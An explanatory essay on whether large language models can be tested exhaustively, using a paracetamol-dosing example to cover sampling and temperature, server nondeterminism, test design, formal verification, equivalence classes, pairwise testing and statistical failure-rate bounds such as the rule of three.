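# Whether large language models can be tested exhaustively, and what that means for relying on their advice

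## How a language model produces an answer, and what it means to test one

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network, trained on a very large collection of text, that generates text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models, and more than a billion people use them. Some ask about the dose of a medicine or the deadline for an appeal, and then act on the answer.

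The obvious way to test whether a model's answers are good enough to act on is to ask it questions and read the answers. But a model can receive and produce far more texts than anyone could ever read. How much that matters depends partly on how the model gets from a question to an answer.

### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It is often more than the user typed, because it can include the provider's hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and documents fetched by a search. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore give the model different prompts.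 Prompts can also be very long. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model's limits as 922,000 tokens in and 128,000 out.

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a step called sampling, the software uses a random number to pick a token, so that a token with probability 0.2 is picked about a fifth of the time. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

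Hydari and Iqbal work through the arithmetic for a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are actions in a customer-service system, but the numbers serve just as well for a medicine. Suppose someone has asked how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take in a day, and the answer so far reads "The daily maximum, in grams, is". Let the four candidates for the next token be "4", "3", "2" and "8". Four grams is the usual limit for a healthy adult. Three or two might be right for someone frail, and eight is enough to damage the liver. With these scores, sampling gives "4" about 64% of the time and "8" about 2% of the time. (One would expect a current model to put far less than 2% on "8". The numbers are there to show the mechanism.)

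Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token *i*. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
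|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| "3" | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| "2" | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| "8" | 0.08% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

So the same model, with the same scores, gives the overdose roughly a hundred times as often at temperature 2 as at 0.5. Some systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and "top-p" sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the toy case at temperature 1, a *k* of 3 or a *p* of 0.95 would remove "8". The model could still recommend an overdose with different wording, such as "two tablets every hour".

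The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before that token. Once "8" is in the text, the probability of every later token is computed from text that includes it. The model may then generate a correction, or an explanation of why eight grams is safe.

### Temperature zero on real servers

A tester can try to remove the randomness by setting *T* to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the same prompt then gives the same answer every time, so the tester needs to try it only once.

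Users of the strongest models often cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always does. The release notes on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

Even where users can set the temperature to zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment that showed this. The company's researchers gave an open model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth,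 where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. (With only three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost.) To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of the scores for someone's question about paracetamol, and if two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that can change which one is chosen. When the researchers replaced the routines with ones that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower. On a separate benchmark, the faster of their two versions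 took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small model on the same texts twice, once alone and once in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of the 32,640 points compared, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. At that rate, and treating the tokens as independent, an answer of 300 tokens has about a 43% chance of at least one change. When they compared whole answers to school mathematics problems, 53.8% differed somewhere between the two conditions. Larger models will have different figures. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) put the share of differing outputs at temperature zero at about a quarter for GPT-4o mini and under a tenth for Llama 3.1 8B, both old models by now.

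In the paracetamol example, the scores of "4" and "3" are 1.15 apart, more than twenty times the largest gap at which any token changed in that first measurement, so rounding would not directly turn one into the other. It could, however, change an earlier word where the choice was close, and the model would then compute its scores for the dose from a different sentence. Most such changes are presumably harmless, as "New York City" was, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that.

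Answers can also vary because providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A prompt someone tested in March may therefore go to a different model in June.

### The four parts of a test

Anyone testing a language model has to choose a set of prompts, a number of tries for each prompt, a grader, and a standard of failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, groups the same choices into tasks (which include their success criteria), trials and graders. The paracetamol question shows how much each choice affects the result.

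People can ask a model about the same drug in very different ways. One person might type "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" Another might type "had 6 panadol since breakfast can i take 2 more", which is probably closer to what people type. A third might ask the textbook question three turns after mentioning a bottle of wine a day. A fourth might not know that the cold remedy they are also taking contains paracetamol. The right answer is not the same for all four, and even where it is, the model's answer may differ. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, notes that small changes of wording can produce different responses. The kinds of prompts in a test, and how often each occurs, make up its prompt distribution. NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a test's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the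 test stands for. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain, because someone had to select the test questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test itself without showing a clear difference on the wider population.

What a test finds also depends on how many times the tester asks. In the toy example at temperature 1, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of not seeing the "8", while one who asks fifty times has about a 62% chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition matters for users too. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of tries, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The model generates a new answer each time someone asks the paracetamol question, so one good answer doesn't guarantee that the next person will get one.

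The grader decides whether an answer is a failure. It can be a program, another model or a person, and all three make some mistakes. A program that flags any number above 4 is fast and cheap, but it would wrongly flag "no more than 8 tablets of 500 mg", which is exactly four grams. A second model can convert tablets to grams, but its verdicts may vary from one run to the next. A pharmacist would be the best judge of the three but is far too expensive for a hundred thousand answers.

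The test also needs a standard for what counts as a failure. The criterion "states a daily maximum above four grams" is clear enough, but it doesn't settle whether a model fails if it correctly gives the four-gram limit to the person with the bottle of wine, gives the right number with no warning about cold remedies, or refuses to answer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict, and two pharmacists might well disagree about several of these answers. Türkoğlu warns graders of every kind to check factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful, because a fluent, kind and well-organised answer can contain the wrong dose.

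A failure rate, the share of answers that are failures when the prompts come from a stated distribution, makes sense only once someone has fixed all four. Otherwise, "The model gets doses wrong 1% of the time" could describe an excellent model judged by a strict standard or a poor one given easy questions. There is not yet much convention to rely on. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, NIST described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

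### The claim against relying on the advice

Exhaustive testing would make most of these choices unnecessary. It means checking a system's behaviour on every possible input and, where the system behaves randomly, every possible output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible answers to a single prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Grading the answer at the end of each branch and adding up the probabilities of the failures would give the exact chance that the prompt produces a failure. Nobody can do this, because the tree has too many branches and every prompt has a separate tree.

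From this, people draw a conclusion about whether anyone should trust the advice. In its strongest form the argument has three steps:

1. The texts that a language model can receive and produce are too many for anyone to check.
2. Therefore, whatever tests the model has passed, failures always remain among the texts that nobody has tested.
3. Therefore nobody should rely on the model's advice where a mistake is costly.

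The first step has support from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's view that for such devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing.

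The second step does not follow from the first by arithmetic, since an untested text may be fine. The way models generate text gives it some support. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, any answer has some chance of appearing, including the eight-gram answer. Nazeri and colleagues accept that this chance may be extremely small in a well-trained model, and add that it is rarely exactly zero. But "failures remain" is then true both of a model that recommends an overdose once in a hundred answers and of one that does so once in a trillion. The argument needs an estimate of the failure rate to show that failures are frequent enough for someone to encounter one.

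The third step also needs a premise about what it takes to rely on anything. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA, in its paper, grants that it may be unreasonable to evaluate every input a device might encounter, and compares the device to a medical student, whom no examiner can test on every kind of case. The agency then outlines an assessment of competence, loosely modelled on how physicians qualify, with benchmark tests, then confirmation in clinical use, and monitoring once the device is on the market. If we could rely only on what can be tested exhaustively, we could not rely on doctors either. A defender of the argument can answer that an examination is good evidence about a student because people who do well on the tested cases tend to be sensible about the untested ones, whereas a language model might pass the same examination and then fail on a question that no competent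 student would get wrong.

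## How many possible texts there are, and what follows from the number

Anyone can work out how many answers a model could give. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers exactly 200 tokens long, which is a paragraph or two. Any of the 100,000 tokens can come first and any of them can come second, so there are $10^{10}$ openings of two tokens and $10^{15}$ of three. In general, a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a length of *L* give $V^L$ texts, which here comes to

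$$(10^5)^{200} = 10^{1000}.$$

Each of these texts is one leaf of the tree that grows from a single prompt. Nazeri and colleagues note that the size of the tree does not depend on the model's parameters. Better training makes the bad branches less likely but does not remove them. The same formula gives the number of possible prompts. At GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 would allow $10^{4{,}610{,}000}$ prompts.

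Nearly all of these texts are gibberish. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, make a similar count with an English dictionary of about 470,000 entries, which yields roughly $10^{17}$ three-word sequences, most of them meaningless. They add that people can type nonsense into a model too, and that this can lead to bad output. Still, nobody needs to grade 200 tokens of gibberish to check a model's answers to a question about paracetamol, so it is fair to ask how many plausible answers there are.

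The number of plausible answers depends on how uncertain each token is, which information theory measures in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely continuations. The toy choice between four doses at temperature 1 carries about 1.4 bits, but many tokens in an ordinary sentence are much easier to predict. If the average is one bit per token, a 200-token answer has about $2^{200}$, or $10^{60}$, plausible versions. A billion computers each grading a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have graded about $4 \times 10^{35}$.

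The result depends heavily on the assumed number of bits per token. At a tenth of a bit per token there would be only $2^{20}$ plausible answers, about a million, and a program could grade them all. But that would cover only one prompt, and if prompts of 100 tokens carry one bit per token, there are about $10^{30}$ plausible prompts. Counting only plausible answers also leaves out the unlikely ones, where one would expect to find the eight-gram dose in a well-trained model.

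Perhaps a tester could judge many answers at once by their shared beginning. Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that once a text is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. If the first three tokens already amount to a failure, the tester can count all $10^{985}$ answers that begin with them as failures. This helps them compute lower bounds on a prompt's failure probability from only part of the tree of possible answers. But a harmless beginning doesn't show that the whole answer is harmless. "You can take 4 grams" is fine until the next words are "every four hours". With advice, even a harmful beginning is not conclusive, since "You can take 8 grams" might continue "but it could destroy your liver".

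### Multipliers and missile defence

The difficulty is much older than language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing every possible multiplication would have meant running $2^{54}$ of them, about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, which would have taken more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. (His undated lecture *On the reliability of programs* uses a slightly different speed and gives 30,000 years.) A tester could try only a tiny sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded, in a now famous line, that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

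Dijkstra's point is that tests cannot rule out failures among the untested texts, not that such failures always remain.

He also observed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, and that in practice only those few had to be right. Programmers nevertheless need all of them to be right, because they write "the product of *a* and *b*" without knowing which numbers *a* and *b* will be. Someone who asks a language model about paracetamol is in an easier position, because they rely on one answer and it may be enough for them that answers to questions like theirs are almost always right.

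Faster hardware has since made Dijkstra's test of the multiplier feasible. A processor that checks a billion products a second would finish it in about seven months, and a thousand of them would finish it in five hours. Exhaustive testing is still impractical for most other programs. Testing a one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers, an example from Pezzè and Young's *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (2008), would take one such processor 585 years. Texts are far harder to test, because each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000, so a computer 100,000 times as fast would let the tester lengthen the answers by only one token.

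A bridge can carry infinitely many different loads, but engineers don't need to test them all. The software engineer David Parnas (1985) explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, which argued that no one could trust the software needed for missile defence. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge or an analog circuit, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If a bridge holds at 20 tonnes and at 30, an engineer who knows that its parts are within their normal operating range can infer that it holds at 25. Software has no such continuity, so "Interpolation is not valid", as Parnas (2005) wrote in his lecture slides, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*. A program can work for 24 and 26 but crash at 25 because somebody typed the wrong symbol in a line that runs only for 25.

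Most of the arithmetic inside a language model is smooth, so a slight shift in the numbers that represent a prompt usually causes only a slight shift in the scores for possible next tokens. But users can only change a prompt by whole tokens, and changing "mg" to "g" multiplies a dose by a thousand. Choosing the next token can also turn a tiny difference between two scores into a different word. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) loosely compares the sensitivity of such systems with that of chaotic systems.

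Similar questions do tend to get similar answers. If a model responded to every change of wording with a random change of content, it would be useless, and a billion people would have noticed. This regularity makes it reasonable to learn from a test about questions outside it. But testers have only observed the regularity, whereas the bridge engineer has a theory for calculating how far the load can move before the answer changes.

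### Knowing without trying every case

In his slides, Parnas also calls Dijkstra's remark "False in theory, but true in practice." It is false in theory because passing every test does prove a system correct if the system is small enough to test completely. Pezzè and Young describe exhaustive testing as a proof by cases, which is a valid kind of proof. Other kinds of proof don't require trying every case. For example, we know that the sum of two even numbers is even, although nobody has tried every pair.

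Engineers can do the same for the multiplier. Write $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_{26}$ for the binary digits of *b*, starting from the right. Then

$$a \times b = \sum_{i=0}^{26} b_i \, 2^i a.$$

Multiplying *a* by $2^i$ only moves its digits *i* places to the left, so one way to build the circuit is to have it add up shifted copies of *a*, one for each digit of *b* that is 1. It can add two numbers column by column, as children do on paper. A column has three inputs (a digit from each number and a carry), and since each is 0 or 1, there are eight cases. An engineer can check all eight. If the columns are identical and each passes its carry to the next, the rules of arithmetic take care of the remaining $2^{54}$ combinations. (This proves that the design is right. A particular chip may still have a broken wire.)

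We may be able to know that a system works even if we cannot try every input. Dijkstra drew this lesson from a circuit that would take 10,000 years to test exhaustively. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, feeding in numbers and reading off results, can only try a sample of inputs, but someone who studies its structure can conclude that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Parnas thought computer hardware was so much more reliable than software because it consisted of many copies of small parts, each of which engineers could test exhaustively. His slides give some idea of how much testing alone can miss. They list 218 discrepancies found in a nuclear plant's software after six years of careful testing, and then a single error in the following 15 years of use and change.

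The proof relied on a precise statement of what the circuit should do and on a structure simple enough to reason about. There is no comparably precise statement of what a language model should do, and its structure is much harder to reason about.

A large language model's structure is known, at least to the company that trained it. Every operation is a multiplication, an addition or something nearly as simple. Because the model has a finite vocabulary and limits on the length of its input and output, one could in principle compute its response to every possible input. Alan Turing's theorem that no program can answer certain questions about programs doesn't prevent this. The practical obstacle is that the model has billions of parameters, and nobody designed them to do separate jobs the way an engineer designs the columns of an adder.

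Researchers have nevertheless proved some properties of smaller neural networks, including some that hold for infinitely many inputs. Suppose a network labels photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious, and researchers want to prove that no small change in brightness can alter the label of one photograph it calls harmless. They calculate lower and upper limits for each number in the network, which saves them from trying each change. If a neuron computes $2x - y$, and both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, its result lies between −1 and 2. They use the limits for one layer to calculate the limits for the next, until they reach the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "harmless" is above the highest possible score for "suspicious", none of those changes can alter the label.

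The limits can be much too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, this method puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0, because the method doesn't account for both terms being the same number. Over many layers the excess width adds up until the two scores overlap and the proof fails, even if the network is stable. Pezzè and Young call this kind of mistake, where a method may reject a good system, pessimistic. Testing makes the optimistic kind, where it may accept a bad one. More careful methods track how the numbers depend on each other, but they take more computation.

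In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues reported significant progress in verifying feedforward networks, where numbers pass through the layers once, and convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. Researchers have explored similar guarantees of stability for transformers, the design behind language models. But Nazeri and colleagues write that existing verification methods do not readily apply to large language models, because the inputs and outputs are enormous, the generation is random, and the harmful behaviours may be very improbable. Their own results are mathematically rigorous but narrow. They bound the chance that one fixed prompt produces an answer that a chosen grader flags. If the grader overlooks a harmful answer such as "two tablets every hour", the bound does not cover it.

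Even a complete guarantee that a network's answers are stable would not show that they are correct. For example, a network that labels every mole harmless is perfectly stable, but it mislabels the cancerous ones.

Ashoff and Rodu take a less ambitious approach to examining a model's internals. They compare how a model arranges word meanings internally with reference arrangements curated by people. To test whether the method could detect damage, they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to treat a set of different words as if they had the same definition. The measurements tracked the damage as the training grew more aggressive. This is useful evidence about whether a model keeps its concepts distinct, but it falls far short of showing that the model will recommend the right dose for someone with liver disease.

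### Writing down what good advice is

Suppose the tools improve until they can handle the largest models. Somebody still has to write down what the tools should prove.

The multiplier's specification takes one line: for all *a* and *b*, the output is their product. Every input has exactly one right output, and no two engineers will disagree about what it is. Pezzè and Young say that a specification should be precise enough to prevent such disagreement. They add that whether a system meets people's actual needs is a separate question, which always takes human judgment.

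For paracetamol, a rule against stating a daily maximum above four grams is precise but not enough, since a model could satisfy it by refusing every question. A better rule might be "every answer states the highest dose that is safe for the person asking". But that dose depends on the state of the person's liver and what is in their cold remedy, and the prompt may mention neither. In that case, no program can determine from the prompt and the answer alone whether the answer is right. The rule could instead require a dose that is "safe, given what the user has written", but this would require a further rule for how much the model should assume about a stranger and when it should ask a question first.

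A committee could settle all this by writing rules, and for some narrow tasks it probably should. Someone might one day prove that a model follows those rules. Deciding whether following them is good for the patient would still require judgment and evidence, as it does with pharmacists who follow written protocols.

Testers also need a way to recognise a right answer. Ma and colleagues point out that a prompt can have many valid answers, which defeats the usual check in software testing, where a program compares the actual output with the expected one. A verification tool would need a formal account of what English sentences mean before it could treat "four grams" and "eight 500 mg tablets" as the same answer. Testers can hand the comparison to a second language model, but then the specification depends on that model's behaviour, which nobody can specify either.

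Pezzè and Young recommend replacing properties that are too hard to check with stricter ones that are easy to check. Java, for instance, rejects any program in which its compiler cannot confirm that a variable receives a value before its first use, even if the program would have run correctly. A similar approach to advice would be a system that takes every dose from a table that pharmacists have approved and lets the model write only the sentences around it. Engineers could verify the lookup by conventional means, and Ma and colleagues likewise say that established methods still work for the ordinary code around a model. But the model would still have to identify which row of the table applies to the person who has "had 6 panadol since breakfast".

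### Grouping inputs that should behave alike

If proof is unavailable and exhaustive testing is impossible, a tester can still try to choose a small number of cases that represent all the rest. Software testers have two well-established ways to do this.

The simpler method is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members the program should treat alike, and to test a few members of each. For example, a conventional program might give a lower paracetamol limit to anyone under 50 kg. A tester could use five weights to represent all the possible ones: 40 and 70 kg, then 49 and 50 kg because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, and an invalid value such as −3 kg.

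This works if 71 kg behaves like 70 and the tester has good reason to think so. Anyone who can read the code can confirm that the program compares the weight with 50 once and uses it for nothing else. Without the code, the tester is guessing. In the formal version of this worry in Parnas's slides, unless you have an upper limit on the number of internal states a machine can be in, you can always invent a machine that passes every test so far and fails another.

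Testers of ordinary software often use a program's branches as a guide to the classes, and try to run each branch at least once. Parnas gives an example of how this can mislead. One program computes the square root of $|x|$ in a single line, while another has separate branches for positive numbers, negative numbers and zero. Both do the same job, but the one with branches needs more tests under this rule. A language model is like the single-line program on a much larger scale. The software performs much the same operations on a question about paracetamol as on a request for a limerick, so one prompt can run nearly all of the code. The cases differ in the numbers the software computes with, and testers can't identify the classes by reading those numbers.

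Testers therefore have to define the classes by meaning. Ma and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Testers can convert prompts into points in a mathematical space, where prompts with related meanings lie near each other, and test prompts from every cluster. Or they can draw up a grid of tasks, styles and levels of complexity and fill in each box. In Ma and colleagues' example, a model given a hundred descriptions of the same programming job, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", should produce working code at least 95% of the time.

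If the dosing program gave the right limit for only 95% of weights above 50 kg, testers would report a bug rather than treat those weights as an equivalence class. Prompts with the same meaning ought to get equivalent answers, but testers also have to check whether they do.

It is also hard to tell which prompts belong together. "My son is 18, how much can he take?" and "My son is 18 months, how much can he take?" differ by one word but have very different right answers. The textbook question and the one about Panadol since breakfast share hardly any words, but the same daily limit may apply to both. Ashoff and Rodu describe how HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, handles small variations. It adds typos and other mild changes to its questions, makes some changes that alter the meaning, and records the model's worst performance across the versions. HELM's developers acknowledge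 that this measures only local robustness, meaning stability near the original questions.

### Six patients instead of 1,024

The other method is for cases where several factors combine. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a patient might affect the advice, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patients. A tester may assume that each fault appears whenever one or two of the facts have particular values, whatever the others are. The test patients then only need to include all four combinations of values for every pair of facts (both true, both false, and each true without the other). Ten facts form 45 pairs, which have 180 combinations in total, and six patients can cover them all.

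| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Under 50 kg | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Liver disease | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Kidney disease | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Drinks heavily | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Takes warfarin | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Takes an epilepsy medicine | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
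| Takes a cold remedy with paracetamol | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has hardly eaten for two days | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Took a dose in the last four hours | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

This works because any two rows include all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Patient 1 has "no" in both. Each row has "yes" for three of the other five patients, and two groups of three chosen from five must overlap, so at least one patient has "yes" in both. No two rows have "yes" for the same three patients, so at least one patient has the first fact without the second, and another has the second without the first.

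The method scales well. With twelve patients, the same construction (six "yes" entries among the eleven patients after the first) covers every pair of values for 462 facts, which can combine in about $10^{139}$ ways. Under the right assumption, a dozen tests can deal with a number this large, which is perhaps the best reason not to be too impressed by $10^{1000}$.

If the assumption is wrong, the six patients can miss the case that matters. No one in the table weighs under 50 kg, drinks heavily and takes the cold remedy, a combination in which a standard dose could do serious harm. Any other six patients would also miss some combinations, because ten facts have 960 combinations of three values and six patients can include at most 720 of them. A tester can cover every combination of three by adding patients, but would then be assuming that no fault requires a combination of four.

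Language causes trouble before the tester reaches that point. The table works for a form with ten boxes because the program receives only those ten facts, but a language model receives sentences. "Drinks heavily" might reach it as "I like a glass or two", in the middle of a paragraph about something else, and the model may respond to the phrasing as much as to the fact. A tester can add rows for phrasing, spelling, language and position in the conversation, and the arithmetic shows that this adds very little work, but nobody has a complete list of the rows. A tester who has never thought of people confusing tablets with grams won't include a row for it, and nothing in the table will show that the row is missing.

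Both methods also rely on the assumption that one try per case is enough. That is reasonable for a conventional dosing program, which gives patient 4 the same answer every time, but not for a model that samples its answers.

Grouping and pairing are still worth doing. They make the tester include the light, elderly patient on warfarin whom a casual set of questions would leave out, and any failure they reveal is real. A clean result is much harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on assumptions about the model's structure that nobody can check. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, faced a similar problem with conventional software, which also had far too many possible input combinations to test. They proposed focusing on how people use the software instead of how it is built, and designing the tests so that statistics could be applied to the results. If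 a tester draws prompts at random from those people actually send, the statistical calculation does not depend on how many prompts are possible.

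## What a finite number of tests can prove

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the questions people send about paracetamol, gives each one to the model once, and finds no failures. The failure rate may be zero, but it may also be one in 10,000, because a model that fails that rarely would get through 3,000 questions without a mistake about three times in four. It is almost certainly not one in 100, since such a model would have made about 30 mistakes. The tester can calculate the rate between these two at which finding no failures becomes hard to believe.

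### Three divided by *n*

If the failure rate is *p*, a single answer is acceptable with probability $1-p$, and *n* independent answers are all acceptable with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. The upper confidence bound at the 95% level is the rate at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

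For small *p*, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is approximately $-p$, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is almost exactly $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut for more than 30 patients. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations.

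| Tests without a failure | Exact bound | 3/*n* | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1 in 34 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives an example that fits the top row. A hospital short of heart monitors puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds, and after six months none of the first 100 has come to harm. The true rate of harm could still be nearly 3%.

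The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a clean result had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how good the tester had reason to think the model was before testing. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. Nazeri and colleagues use a formula that gives about $3.7/n$ at 95%, because they also calculate a lower bound and split the 5% risk of error between the two.

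This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible texts. A nurse takes the same few millilitres of blood from a large patient as from a small one, because blood is well mixed. Drawing prompts at random does the same job as the mixing. If failures make up one answer in 100, a random draw has a 1% chance of hitting one, whether the model has $10^{60}$ plausible answers or $10^{1000}$. A tester can therefore work out an upper limit on how often failures occur without being able to list all the untested ones.

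That bound applies to the average failure rate over one distribution of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 comes from someone with liver disease, and the model gives all of these people a dose that is dangerous for them. The overall failure rate is only 0.02%, below the bound of 0.1%, and the tester has a 55% chance of drawing 3,000 prompts without including any of theirs. The bound is correct, but someone with liver disease can't use it to judge their own risk. To get a bound of 0.1% for them, the tester would have to draw 3,000 prompts from people like them. Even then, the bound would apply to the answers as a group, and a person reading one answer would not know whether it was one of the bad ones.

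### When failures turn up

A tester who finds some failures can reason in the same way: how high could the failure rate be before a result this good became unlikely? The Clopper–Pearson method answers this exactly. For *x* failures in *n* tests, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *x* failures or fewer. With no failures it shrinks to $(1-p)^n$, which brings back the earlier formula. For 3,000 tests the results are:

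| Failures seen | Share of answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The method also gives a lower bound. With three failures, and the 5% split between the two ends, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. If no test fails, the lower bound is zero, so the result cannot show that failures exist. Nazeri and colleagues illustrate this with one fixed prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, none of the sampled answers was harmful and the lower bound stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1, four were harmful, and the interval jumped as they appeared.

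### From a rate to a number of people

The expected number of failures is the number of answers multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this calculation to estimate the number of incidents from test results. If a billion people each ask a model one question a day, a failure rate of one per million answers means 1,000 failures a day. Finding no failures in 3 million tested answers does not rule out that rate.

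To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 3 billion answers without a failure, or three days of everyone's questions. In general, it takes 3*N* tests without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the next *N* answers will contain no more than one failure on average.

A rate of one failure per million answers looks much better to one user than to the model's provider. Somebody who asks ten questions a day for fifty years will receive about 182,500 answers and has a 17% chance of ever meeting a failure. The provider answers so many more questions that it can expect to cause harm within a morning.

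### A million years of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in systems such as aircraft controls, which were often required to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such a figure. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

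The two NASA researchers also examined shortcuts, such as repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take around 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate, which takes far fewer tests, and calculate the joint rate from it. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs,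 the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testers would have to measure joint failures directly to rule them out, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

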